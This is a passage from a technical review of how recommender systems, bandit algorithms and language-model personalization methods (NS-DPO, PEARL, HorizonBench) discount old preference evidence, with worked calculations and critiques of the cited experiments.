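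Koren used exponential decay only in his second model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of other films. The model multiplies the influence of a rating given Δt days earlier or later by e^(−βΔt), with a separate β learned for each user. Adding this decay and the terms for changing popularity and generosity reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. Koren still weighted every past rating equally when fitting the model, so that old ratings could show which films go together.

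Ding and Li had made the same division, decaying a user's old ratings when making a prediction but using all ratings at full weight to calculate the similarity between films. Their study conflicts with Koren's less than it seems to, because the decay Koren rejects also weakens old ratings as evidence about films, which change much less than people do.

The exact shape of the decay mattered little. The 2010 article reports about the same accuracy with 1/(1 + βΔt), the same form as the discount exponent derived earlier for a single old batch under random drift.

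### When later studies found forgetting useful

Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals (2022), in *Are We Forgetting Something?*, disputed the practice of training on all available data. They tuned how far back the training data went for seven methods, using page views from two news sites and three shops. For a standard item-based method, the best training window was two hours at one news site and five at the other. At the shops it ranged from 9.5 to 99 days. For some methods at two of the shops, the best window covered all the data available for tuning.

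This window limited only the data from which the program learned how items relate, and the program still used each person's earlier views to make predictions. News articles lose their relevance quickly, so what the program learned yesterday may be useless today, even if readers' interests haven't changed. The result supports fast forgetting about news articles, but it isn't evidence that a reader's preferences change within hours. The researchers used a single test period for each data set. All three list Froomle, a company that runs recommender systems, as an affiliation.

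*Time-aware Collaborative Filtering with the Piecewise Decay Function* (2010) reports that decay also raised the hit rate in a study of web bookmarks, by 11% to 63%. Hit rate measures how often the recommendations included something the user went on to choose.

In *Forgetting Techniques for Stream-based Matrix Factorization in Recommender Systems*, Matuszyk, Vinagre and colleagues add that even new evidence can be misleading, as when a user buys a present for someone else. They compared eleven ways of selecting what to forget with an otherwise identical program that forgot nothing, and found that forgetting brought significant improvements on seven of eight data sets.

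Two of their rules act when a new rating moves the program's description of the user by more than that user's average plus a set number of standard deviations. One rule ignores the new rating, on the assumption that the item was a present or that someone else in the household rated it, while the other forgets the user's earlier ratings, on the assumption that the user has changed. A single rating can't show which assumption is right, and the number of standard deviations has to be tuned for each data set.

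Other work supports Koren's view that old evidence keeps some value. According to *How to Retrain Recommender System?* (2020), companies mostly retrain on the whole record, and a program that continues training on new data alone tends to lose users' long-term interests. *Sliding Window Training* (2024) compared training on a fixed window of recent events with training that also used a longer history of up to 1,000 events per user. The longer history gave better results on every reported measure, in tests that included both old and future choices.

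These studies used different kinds of data and different tests, so they can't settle how much forgetting is best in general. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) argues that standard evaluations aren't designed to show whether a system retains old patterns or adapts to new ones, and that few researchers have measured adaptation.

### Choosing what to offer

The recommenders in these studies learn from a fixed record. An assistant that chooses which reply to show affects its own evidence, because it learns only about the replies it shows. The standard model for this is the bandit problem, in which an agent picks one of several options each round and observes only that option's result.

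The agent's regret in a round is the expected value of the best option minus that of the option it chose. If the user would rate a brief reply 8 and the agent shows a detailed one they would rate 6, the regret is 2. The agent tries to keep its total regret low over all T rounds, even though the best option may change.

Many bandit methods add a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimated value and choose the option with the highest sum. Garivier and Moulines studied two versions for options whose values change over time. The discounted version uses exponential forgetting, and the sliding-window version keeps only the results from the last W rounds. In both, the margin grows for an option that hasn't been shown for a while, so the method eventually tries it again.

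Suppose an assistant shows brief replies every week and multiplies the weight of past evidence by λ = 0.9 each week. Brief replies have an estimated value of 7 and a total weight of 10. Detailed replies have an estimate of 5 and a total weight of 5 when the assistant stops showing them. The assistant chooses the style with the higher sum of estimate and margin, where the margin is two standard errors. If σ = 1, the sums are 7.6 for brief replies and 5.9 for detailed ones. After 21 weeks the margin for detailed replies has grown from 0.9 to 2.7, so their sum is higher than that of brief replies and the assistant shows a detailed reply. With the same margin rule but no forgetting, it would keep showing brief replies and could miss a change in the user's taste for detail.

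The loss of precision that causes windup in other settings is useful here because it prompts the agent to collect new evidence. But if the user still dislikes detailed replies, the assistant repeats the experiment about every ten weeks, losing two points each time.

### Setting the discount from a variation budget

Bandit theory usually makes no assumption about when or how θ changes. It limits only the total change, which is called the variation budget:

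B = Σ |θₜ₊₁ − θₜ|

With several options, each term is the largest change in any option's value in that round. A user whose preference jumps once by 3 points has a budget of 3, and so does a user whose preference rises by 0.03 points a week for 100 weeks.

A rough calculation shows how to choose λ from B. Write M for the effective memory, 1/(1−λ). After a change of size s, the stale bias starts near s and shrinks by the factor λ each round, so it adds up to about sM over time. All the changes together therefore add at most about MB to the regret. With K options sharing the memory, each estimate rests on about M/K results and has a typical error of σ√(K/M). Ignoring constant factors and logarithms, the total regret over T rounds is at most about

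MB + Tσ√(K/M)

The first term comes from stale evidence and the second from having too little. Their sum is smallest at

M = (Tσ√K / 2B)^(2/3)

and is then of order B^(1/3) T^(2/3). With two options, σ = 1 and a budget of 3 points over 100 weeks, the best effective memory is about 8 weeks, or λ = 0.88. If the same 3 points are spread over 1,000 weeks, it is about 38 weeks, or λ = 0.97.

The average regret per round is of order (B/T)^(1/3), and the best memory is of order (B/T)^(−2/3). Han and colleagues derived the same powers for averaging recent periods. If B grows in proportion to T, as it does under a random walk, the average regret doesn't shrink to zero however long the agent runs. To set the best memory, the agent also has to know B in advance, which it usually can't measure directly.

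### Options that share parameters, and choices between replies

An agent with many possible replies can't estimate each one separately, but it can use the linear model from recursive least squares, in which a rating of one reply is also evidence about others. Russac, Vernade and Cappé used exponential weights for such models in 2019. Son and colleagues report that Faury and colleagues (2021) and Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to generalized linear bandits, which include logistic models of yes-or-no answers and choices.

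The rough calculation above doesn't carry over directly to shared parameters. Suppose the agent has one old rating of a reply that was 90% about work and one new rating of a reply entirely about work, and the user's base level of detail rose by one point in between. If the agent fits both ratings exactly, it estimates the base level ten points too low and the extra detail for work ten points too high. The errors are ten times the size of the change because the two replies were so similar. A proof must either restrict which options the agent sees or allow for this magnification in its bound.

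With logistic feedback, the agent maximizes the sum of the log predicted probabilities of past answers, each weighted by λ^age. A running average isn't enough for this, so the agent has to refit the model or use an approximation.

Each choice also carries less information than a rating. If the user picks one of two replies with probability p, the agent learns about as much about the difference in scores as it would from a direct measurement with variance 1/(p(1−p)). This variance is 4 when the replies are equally attractive and 9.5 when the user picks one of them 88% of the time. Since M is proportional to σ^(2/3), the best memory in the example rises from 8 weeks to about 13 weeks in the first case and 17 in the second. An agent can shorten it by showing pairs the user is likely to be undecided between.

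### Why the theory and the Netflix result seem to disagree

According to bandit theory, one should forget old evidence whenever preferences change enough. The Netflix customers' preferences did change, but forgetting made predictions worse. One reason is that a variation budget includes the full size of every change, even those that soon reverse.

Suppose a user's preference varies from week to week around a fixed level, with independent deviations that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent should average all the ratings equally, because last week's deviation doesn't help predict next week's. If σ = 1, predicting next week's θ from the last rating alone gives an expected squared error of 1.5, compared with 0.26 for the average of 100 ratings. The budget formula nevertheless recommends an effective memory of little more than one rating, because the weekly changes add up to about 56 points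 over 100 weeks.

The formula is so cautious because it has to cover every pattern that adds up to the same total change. One such pattern is a jump of 5.6 points every ten weeks, which would make old ratings badly misleading. The importance of Koren's one-day terms suggests that much of the change in film ratings was temporary.

In the simplest bandit problem, an old result is evidence only about the value of one option, and that value may have changed completely. In collaborative filtering, an old rating also helps the program learn about films and other people.

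### Preferences that return

Some preferences change and later change back. Suppose a user has a deadline every fourth week and wants a detail level of 4 that week, but 7 in the other three. An agent with λ = 0.905 starts each deadline week with an estimate of about 6.4. Weighting all past ratings equally lowers the estimate only to 6.25, and forgetting faster raises it. No forgetting factor can bring it below 6.25 because, as with last July's holiday choices, forgetting can't give older ratings more weight than newer ones.

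A method that resets after detecting a change has a similar problem. It may adapt to the deadline, but it discards the evidence about ordinary weeks that it will need a few days later. The variation budget is misleading here too, because it reaches about 150 points in 100 weeks even though the agent has only two values to learn.

Weights that peak at ages of four, eight and twelve weeks would work if the deadlines were perfectly regular. If they aren't, the agent can't identify the relevant evidence by age and has to record the circumstances. Koren shows how to do this by adding a term for each recurring period, such as a day of the week or a season, to the user's usual level. He found no periodic effects with significant predictive power in the Netflix ratings. That result may be specific to films, since a user's work schedule is more likely to affect what they want from an assistant than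 how they rate a film.

A preference can also seem to return because two people share an account. Koren suggests treating ratings given close together in time as coming from the same household member.

Another approach selects old evidence by its resemblance to the present situation, whatever its age. *RaSeRec* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this for sequences of choices and reports better recommendations on three data sets. Because the program searches sequences from many users, the gains don't show how useful a person's own earlier preferences would be.

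In the deadline example, a separate estimate for deadline weeks would use only 13 ratings after a year. If both preferences are otherwise stable, its expected squared error in those weeks is about 0.08, compared with at least 5 for any single forgetting factor. But if the user's preferred level of detail dropped by less than about a quarter of a point in deadline weeks, one average over the whole year would be more accurate.

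## Discounting old preferences in language-model training and personalization, 2024 to 2026

Koren could test exponential decay on film ratings with real dates spanning six years. Researchers who have since tried the idea on language models have mostly had to simulate changes in preference.

### Discounting comparisons by age

Many language models learn from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these picks without first fitting a separate model of the scores. It takes a reply's score to be the amount by which training has raised that reply's probability,

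r(a) = c ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where π(a) is the reply's probability under the model in training, π₀(a) is its probability under the starting model, and c is a fixed scale. DPO puts the difference in scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

In NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO), which Son and colleagues first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, every comparison also has a date. Let h be the score of the reply the person picked minus the score of the other one. The model minimizes

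loss = −Σ λ^age ln[1/(1 + e^(−h))]

At λ = 0.95, a comparison from 20 steps ago has 36% of the weight of a new one. At λ = 1, the formula is ordinary DPO.

Each term of the loss is a negative log-likelihood, so multiplying it by λ^age is the same as raising the likelihood to the power λ^age. Stabilized forgetting and the power prior apply the same exponents to old evidence. For their theoretical analysis, Son and colleagues add an undiscounted penalty on large parameters, which amounts to keeping a Gaussian initial prior at full weight. The trained model then corresponds to the peak of the posterior from stabilized forgetting. Training finds only this peak, so it doesn't provide a measure of confidence in the estimate.

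If two replies have been compared only once, ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by pushing their scores further apart. Without a penalty or early stopping, a model flexible enough to fit every comparison separately would eventually fit the old ones too, however small their weights. The discount changes the result only where old and new comparisons pull the same parameters in different directions.

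### Learning error and tracking error

Son and colleagues split the error in the estimated parameters into two terms. The learning error is the estimation noise plus a small contribution from the penalty. The noise comes from the random part of each pick, which is the difference between what the person chose and the probability of that choice at the time. The tracking error is the stale bias, which comes from the difference between that probability and the one today's preference would give.

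They derive a limit on the regret, which here is the expected score of the best model's replies minus that of the trained model's. Let d be the number of parameters, T the number of time steps and B the variation budget, the total distance that the parameters move. With a steady number of comparisons per step, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit has the form

√(d(1−λ)) + √d·B/(T(1−λ))

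The first term is the learning error and the second is the tracking error. Son and colleagues set

1 − λ = √(B/(dT))

and conclude that the regret is at most of order d√B·n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. For fixed preferences, the standard rate is n^(−1/2), and four times as many are enough.

With this discount and B held fixed, the learning error shrinks as T^(−1/4) while the tracking error shrinks faster, as T^(−1/2), so the rule forgets faster than it needs to on long records. If the same limit holds for other values of λ, the two errors balance when 1−λ is of order (B/T)^(2/3), which gives regret of order (B/T)^(1/3). These are the same powers as in the bandit problem, so the slower n^(−1/4) rate probably comes from the choice of λ and not from any special difficulty in learning from comparisons.

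The theorem covers models whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features, and it requires B to be known. It also assumes a minimum number of comparisons at every step, which rules out the long gaps without data that cause windup. The starting model's replies must vary in every feature, a condition that plays the role of persistent excitation.

### Tests with simulated drift

The first test used a synthetic preference with eight parameters and 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The preference stayed fixed for 33 steps, moved gradually for the next 33 and then stayed fixed. Ordinary DPO was the least accurate method. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of new choices correctly for every λ from 0.5 to 0.97. The parameters moved a total distance of about 3.1, so the rule above gives λ = 0.94, which is within that range.

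A sliding window covering only the last 33 steps became about as accurate as NS-DPO but needed more training. Longer windows did worse because they included the period when the preference was changing. Because the preference had already stopped changing, the test measures how well methods recover from a past change, not how well they follow one still in progress.

For their language-model tests, Son and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters. One data set contained survey questions about global issues and answers from people in different countries. They gradually replaced American opinions with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, keeping only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points. With λ = 0.95, NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored the dates. Adding the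 date to the model's prompt made little difference.

Another test used preferences from two reward models, which are programs that score replies. One model chose the preferred replies up to a certain step, and the other chose them afterwards. NS-DPO beat the undiscounted methods by up to 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the choices. Son and colleagues report that the methods performed equally well when the switch reversed 70% of the choices or fewer.

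A calculation shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose the preference switches at step 81, so only the last 20 of the 100 steps reflect the current preference. The table shows the share of training weight that falls on choices that agree with the current preference.

| Choices reversed by the switch | Equal weights | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 60% | 82% |
| All | 20% | 65% |

If the switch reverses half the old choices, they agree with the new preference as often as they contradict it. They then behave like random noise, which a large data set can average out. If the switch reverses every old choice, weighting old and new choices equally trains the model to prefer the wrong replies.

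When preferences didn't switch, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO were equally accurate. This doesn't show that discounting is harmless for an assistant learning about one person, because the training set was much larger than one user's history might be. It had 10,000 comparisons, and discounting at λ = 0.95 left as much information as about 3,900 at full weight, which was evidently enough. If one user had made 50 choices over the same period, the same discount would leave the equivalent of about 19.

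A third set of tests switched from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety. Here Son and colleagues calculated λ from the date of the switch:

λ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − date of the switch)

For a switch at step 80, this gives λ = 0.77, and comparisons from the time of the switch get only 0.5% of the weight of new ones. At λ = 0.95 they would get 36%. An assistant wouldn't normally know when the switch happened, so these results are closer to a best case. When the preference changed gradually instead, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points. The printed formula for the gradual change swaps the weights on the two scores, which would make the preference jump, drift back and jump again, but this may be only a misprint.

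The reward-model tests used random dates, so the topics of the comparisons didn't change over time as a real user's questions would. All the tests pooled comparisons into one data set with one λ. They show that discounting can help a model follow a large change in the preferences it is trained on, but not how often such changes occur.

### Restoring uncertainty after a surprising error

An assistant can also personalize its replies without retraining the language model, by generating several and learning which one the user would rate highest. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) trains a small neural network to make this choice. It lowers the assistant's confidence only in the directions where predictions were surprisingly wrong.

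The network describes each combination of user and reply by a vector g with 128 entries, and it predicts a rating μ between 0 and 1. The agent also maintains the matrix A = I + Σ ggᵀ. This is the precision matrix R from recursive least squares, with g in place of φ and no forgetting. The agent's uncertainty about a reply is s = √(gᵀA⁻¹g), and it shows the reply with the highest value of

μ + 4εs

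where ε is a running average of the absolute errors in its predictions for that user. When ε is small, the agent nearly always shows the reply with the highest predicted rating. When its predictions have been poor, it tries more of the replies it is unsure about.

Each new rating adds ggᵀ to A as usual. If the absolute error e is larger than ε, and ε is above 0.05, the agent then makes a second update:

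A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + 0.01e²ggᵀ

PEARL adds variance only after a surprise, only in the direction of g, and in proportion to the squared error, whereas the Kalman filter in the earlier example adds the same variance every week.

Suppose the agent has a precision of 50 about both detail and formality, and the next reply depends only on detail, with g = (1, 0). An ordinary update would raise the precision about detail to 51. If the prediction was wrong by 0.5, the second update then lowers it to 45, and the precision about formality stays at 50. For errors of this size, the two updates cancel when precision is about 20, so repeated surprises reduce a high precision only gradually and don't reduce a low one. A separate cap keeps the uncertainty in every direction at or below its initial value, which prevents windup as the floor in exponential resetting does.

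The agent becomes less certain in the direction of the reply it showed, which may differ from the preference that changed. If a reply depends equally on detail and formality, a poor rating makes the agent less sure of the user's taste for both, even if only the taste for detail has changed. The agent would need to show replies with different mixtures of the two to tell which taste had changed.

The test for a surprise is also weak. After each rating, the average error ε becomes 30% of its old value plus 70% of the latest error, so its effective memory is only 1.4 ratings. If the errors were just normally distributed noise around a fixed preference, about 47% of them would exceed ε. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy expect the second update to be rare when predictions are good, but report that it occurs in about 40% of interactions. Making this update after every rating lowered the score in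 their main experiment only from 0.641 to 0.637.

### The argument for forgetting selectively

The case for PEARL is based on how much uncertainty each method adds to the agent's beliefs. Suppose those beliefs have d independent directions, of which s have changed. Ordinary exponential forgetting raises the variance by the same percentage in every direction. If all directions start with equal variance, only s/d of the added variance goes to the directions that changed, so the method adds d/s times as much as necessary. A method that adds variance only in the changed directions avoids this excess.

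With d = 128 and s = 5, the ratio is about 26. For example, if every direction has a variance of 0.02, raising the variance of each of the five changed directions by 0.01 adds 0.05 in total. To give those five the same increase, exponential forgetting has to raise all 128 variances by half, which adds 1.28.

The ratio d/s holds only if A is well conditioned, meaning its largest and smallest eigenvalues are similar in size. The ratio falls to about 3.5 if the unchanged directions start with a variance of 0.002, and rises to nearly 250 if they start with 0.2. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that preferences go stale where the model is most confident, which would make exponential forgetting even more wasteful than d/s suggests. Their evidence is that, after people's ratings were inverted, prediction errors were larger for those who had said they cared strongly about helpfulness, fluency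 or factuality. The correlations were only 0.13 to 0.18, and there was no correlation for creativity.

The argument also assumes that the selective method is given the changed directions, although finding them is the hard part. It is based on added variance, which doesn't translate directly into worse choices.

### Results with inverted ratings

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a public data set in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models. They kept only conversations with four replies whose ratings differed clearly. After training the network on part of the data, they inverted the ratings of half the users, so these users' favourite replies became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating, from 0 to 1, of the replies each method chose by the end.

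| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Reset all confidence when average error is high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without the second update | 0.616 |
| Discount all confidence, λ = 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Always show the reply with the highest prediction | 0.601 |
| Discount all confidence, λ = 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Sliding window, last 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Choose at random | 0.542 |
| Never update the network | 0.541 |

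The best possible score was 0.875. When no ratings were inverted, PEARL scored 0.681 and greedy selection, which always shows the highest prediction, scored 0.684, so PEARL's extra trials lowered its score only slightly. In a separate comparison with the same settings, greedy selection scored 0.613 after the inversion, which would reduce PEARL's lead from 4.0 points to 2.8.

In a smaller simulation with ten users and ten fixed replies, PEARL scored 0.848 after every preference had been inverted, compared with 0.776 for random selection and 0.711 for greedy selection. Greedy selection kept showing the replies it had ranked highest before the inversion and learned nothing about the others.

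The experiment on PRISM is less informative about selective forgetting. The argument for that method concerns a person who changes some preferences and keeps others. The experiment inverted the ratings of half the users and left the rest unchanged. Inverting a user's ratings reverses all their preferences at once, including any preference for accurate answers.

The experiment also did not test how much weight old ratings should have, because every method that updated the network trained it on only the latest 2,000 observations, all from after the inversion. The old preferences remained only in what the network had learned beforehand. The two discounted versions used λ to reduce the agent's confidence, which affected the replies it tried, but did not apply λ to the training data.

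The discounted versions were also at a disadvantage. The agent rebuilds A roughly every 1,000 interactions. At λ = 0.99, the variance in a direction with no new evidence would grow about 23,000-fold in that time. The description of this version mentions no cap like PEARL's to limit this windup. At λ = 0.999, the variance grows at most 2.7-fold, which explains why the result was so close to the result with no discount. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy conclude that uniform discounting is always either too mild or too aggressive, but they tested no value of λ between 0.99 and 0.999.

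The sliding window counted interactions from all users together. A window of 1,000 holds less than one interaction per user, so a person's last rating had usually dropped out before that person returned. The low score shows that a very short memory hurts performance. A separate window for each user, or a discount based on elapsed time, might have done much better.

The scores in the table also come after ten passes through the same conversations. An agent can try a different reply on one pass and use what it learned when the same four replies come up again, but a real assistant would seldom see the same replies again. After the first pass, PEARL led greedy selection by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. At that stage, greedy selection led by 1.3 points when only a quarter of users had changed, and PEARL led by 4.7 when three quarters had changed.

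When the ratings of three quarters of the users changed gradually over the first three passes, PEARL finished at 0.641, the version without its second update at 0.639, and greedy selection at 0.605. Most of PEARL's gain over greedy selection came from trying more replies for users whose ratings had become hard to predict, and almost none came from choosing which directions to forget.

### Preferences that change during six months of conversation

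NS-DPO and PEARL both receive new choices or ratings that reflect the changed preference. But in conversation, a user may mention a new job and never say that they now want a different kind of reply. Li and colleagues built *HorizonBench* to test this situation, with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with a history of about 4,300 messages.

One simulated user owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, while getting over a breakup, she likes encouragement in the form of stories. A series of events that autumn, including a fire at the restaurant, changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The correct reply is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong replies is a story.

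Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest accuracy of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. These figures understate how well the models would do on ordinary questions, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history. Four of those five models were among the 25 tested. With a looser filter, average accuracy rose from 26.3% to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%.

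Average accuracy was 25.1% when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't. The models did very poorly even with stable preferences, so the small gap is weak evidence about why they failed on the changed ones.

The problem persisted in another version of the test with shorter histories, in which the user had expressed the preference within the two weeks before the question. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences widened to 5.7 points, and 47.7% of wrong answers matched the old preference. An agent that judged evidence only by the date of the user's last statement would have treated these preferences as fresh.

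### Missing a change and keeping the old preference

A model can choose the old preference because it doesn't detect the change, or because it detects the change but doesn't act on it. Li and colleagues separated these failures by testing two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions. They first gave the models the full history, then only the relevant conversations, and finally added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference.

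| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra, correct | GPT-6 Astra, old preference | Gemini 4 Argon, correct | Gemini 4 Argon, old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the difficulty wasn't in finding the evidence. Adding a sentence stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19). These estimates are imprecise because the test had only 200 questions. An irrelevant sentence in the same place didn't affect GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, and its 4.6-point effect on Gemini 4 Argon's could be chance.

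The models could have inferred many of the changes. Given the old preference and what the user said about the event, at least two of three people chose the intended new preference on 87% of 60 sampled questions. The 22 and 11 points therefore roughly measure how often the models failed to infer a change that the history implied.

Even after the user had stated the new preference, GPT-6 Astra chose the old one 24.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 17.0% of the time. If their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies, these figures would have been about 13% and 8%. The differences of about 12 and 9 points suggest that the models also had trouble dropping a preference they had been told was out of date. Some of these errors may have another cause, since both models misjudged which preference a reply expressed in about 18% of cases.

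### Selecting memories by date

A time discount could help with the second failure by reducing the weight of the old preference, but it can do little about the first. In 109 of the 200 questions, the event was the only evidence of the change. The user had never expressed the new preference, so no weighting of past statements could reveal it. At best, a discount would make the agent less confident in the old preference, which might lead it to ask the user.

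*HorizonBench* comes closest to testing time decay with a memory that keeps only the ten most recent messages. On questions about changed preferences, this memory reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 52.1% to 42.8%, and the other four models tested also lost accuracy. Selecting ten messages by keyword gave Claude Opus 4.5 a similar score, 42.2%. Keeping only ten of about 4,300 messages is too extreme a cutoff for the result to be evidence against a gradual discount.

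Keyword search has a different weakness. It found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of the questions, less than the 22.1% expected from choosing messages at random. For example, a user who describes a fire at her restaurant doesn't mention how she likes to receive encouragement, so a search for that preference misses the message that explains why it changed.

Li and colleagues also tried two methods that store a summary of the user. With Mem0, which extracts memories as conversations arrive, GPT-4.1 was 19.9% accurate, compared with 19.3% when it used the full history. In another test, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote notes about the user from the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason. Answering from these notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0% respectively, well below their scores from reading the conversations directly. Summaries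 that omit an event, or don't connect it with a preference, lose the evidence the agent would need to revise its belief later.

These results favour something like Ameen's management by exception, with an event in the conversation interrupting the routine discount. The model would have to identify which preferences the event affects. It could then discount only those and ask the user about the most important ones.

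### How fast people's preferences change

The best discount depends on how often and how much people's preferences change, but most public data sets of ratings and choices can't be used to measure this. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compared five large ones. Three don't identify users across conversations, so nobody can follow a person's choices over time. OpenAssistant and PRISM do, but OpenAssistant's typical user made fewer than five contributions, and PRISM averaged only 3.3 conversations per person after filtering.

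The survey that Li and colleagues used to set the rate of change in *HorizonBench* is an exception. Its 160 participants rated the same 52 everyday preferences seven times in 13 weeks, along with the six preferences that each planned event might affect. The ratings cover general tastes, such as spicy food or working in teams, not choices between replies. The participants were also unusual, since all but one were aged 18 to 39 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

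The survey supports the idea that an event usually changes only some of a person's related preferences. In the 17.5% of events that counted as changing someone's preferences, an average of 2.6 of the six related ratings moved by three points or more. An agent that discarded all its evidence about the related preferences after such an event would, on average, lose good evidence about more than half of them.

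Smaller movements help show how much of the 17.5% could be noise. If no preference had changed and every rating carried normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point, about 58% of events would have had two to five ratings that moved by at least two points. The observed figure was 45.7%, so the typical noise must have been smaller. Noise just large enough to produce 45.7% would account for only about 4% of events at the three-point threshold. This suggests that most of the 17.5% reflects real change, unless a minority of careless participants produced many of the large movements.

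Someone could use the 52 repeated ratings to estimate the noise and the drift separately. If a preference follows a random walk, two ratings given m weeks apart differ by an amount with variance

2σ² + mq²

The noise adds the same amount at every interval, while drift adds more as m grows. A plot of the variance against the interval would therefore have intercept 2σ² and slope q². With σ = 1 and q = 0.1, the variance would rise from 2.02 at two weeks to 2.12 at twelve.

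If the preferences moved independently, this difference of 0.10 would be nearly three times its standard error with 160 people and 52 preferences. For one person, the standard error would be about four times the difference. Thirteen weeks of ratings could therefore show a group's average rate of drift, but an agent would need a much longer record to learn that a particular user changes faster than most.
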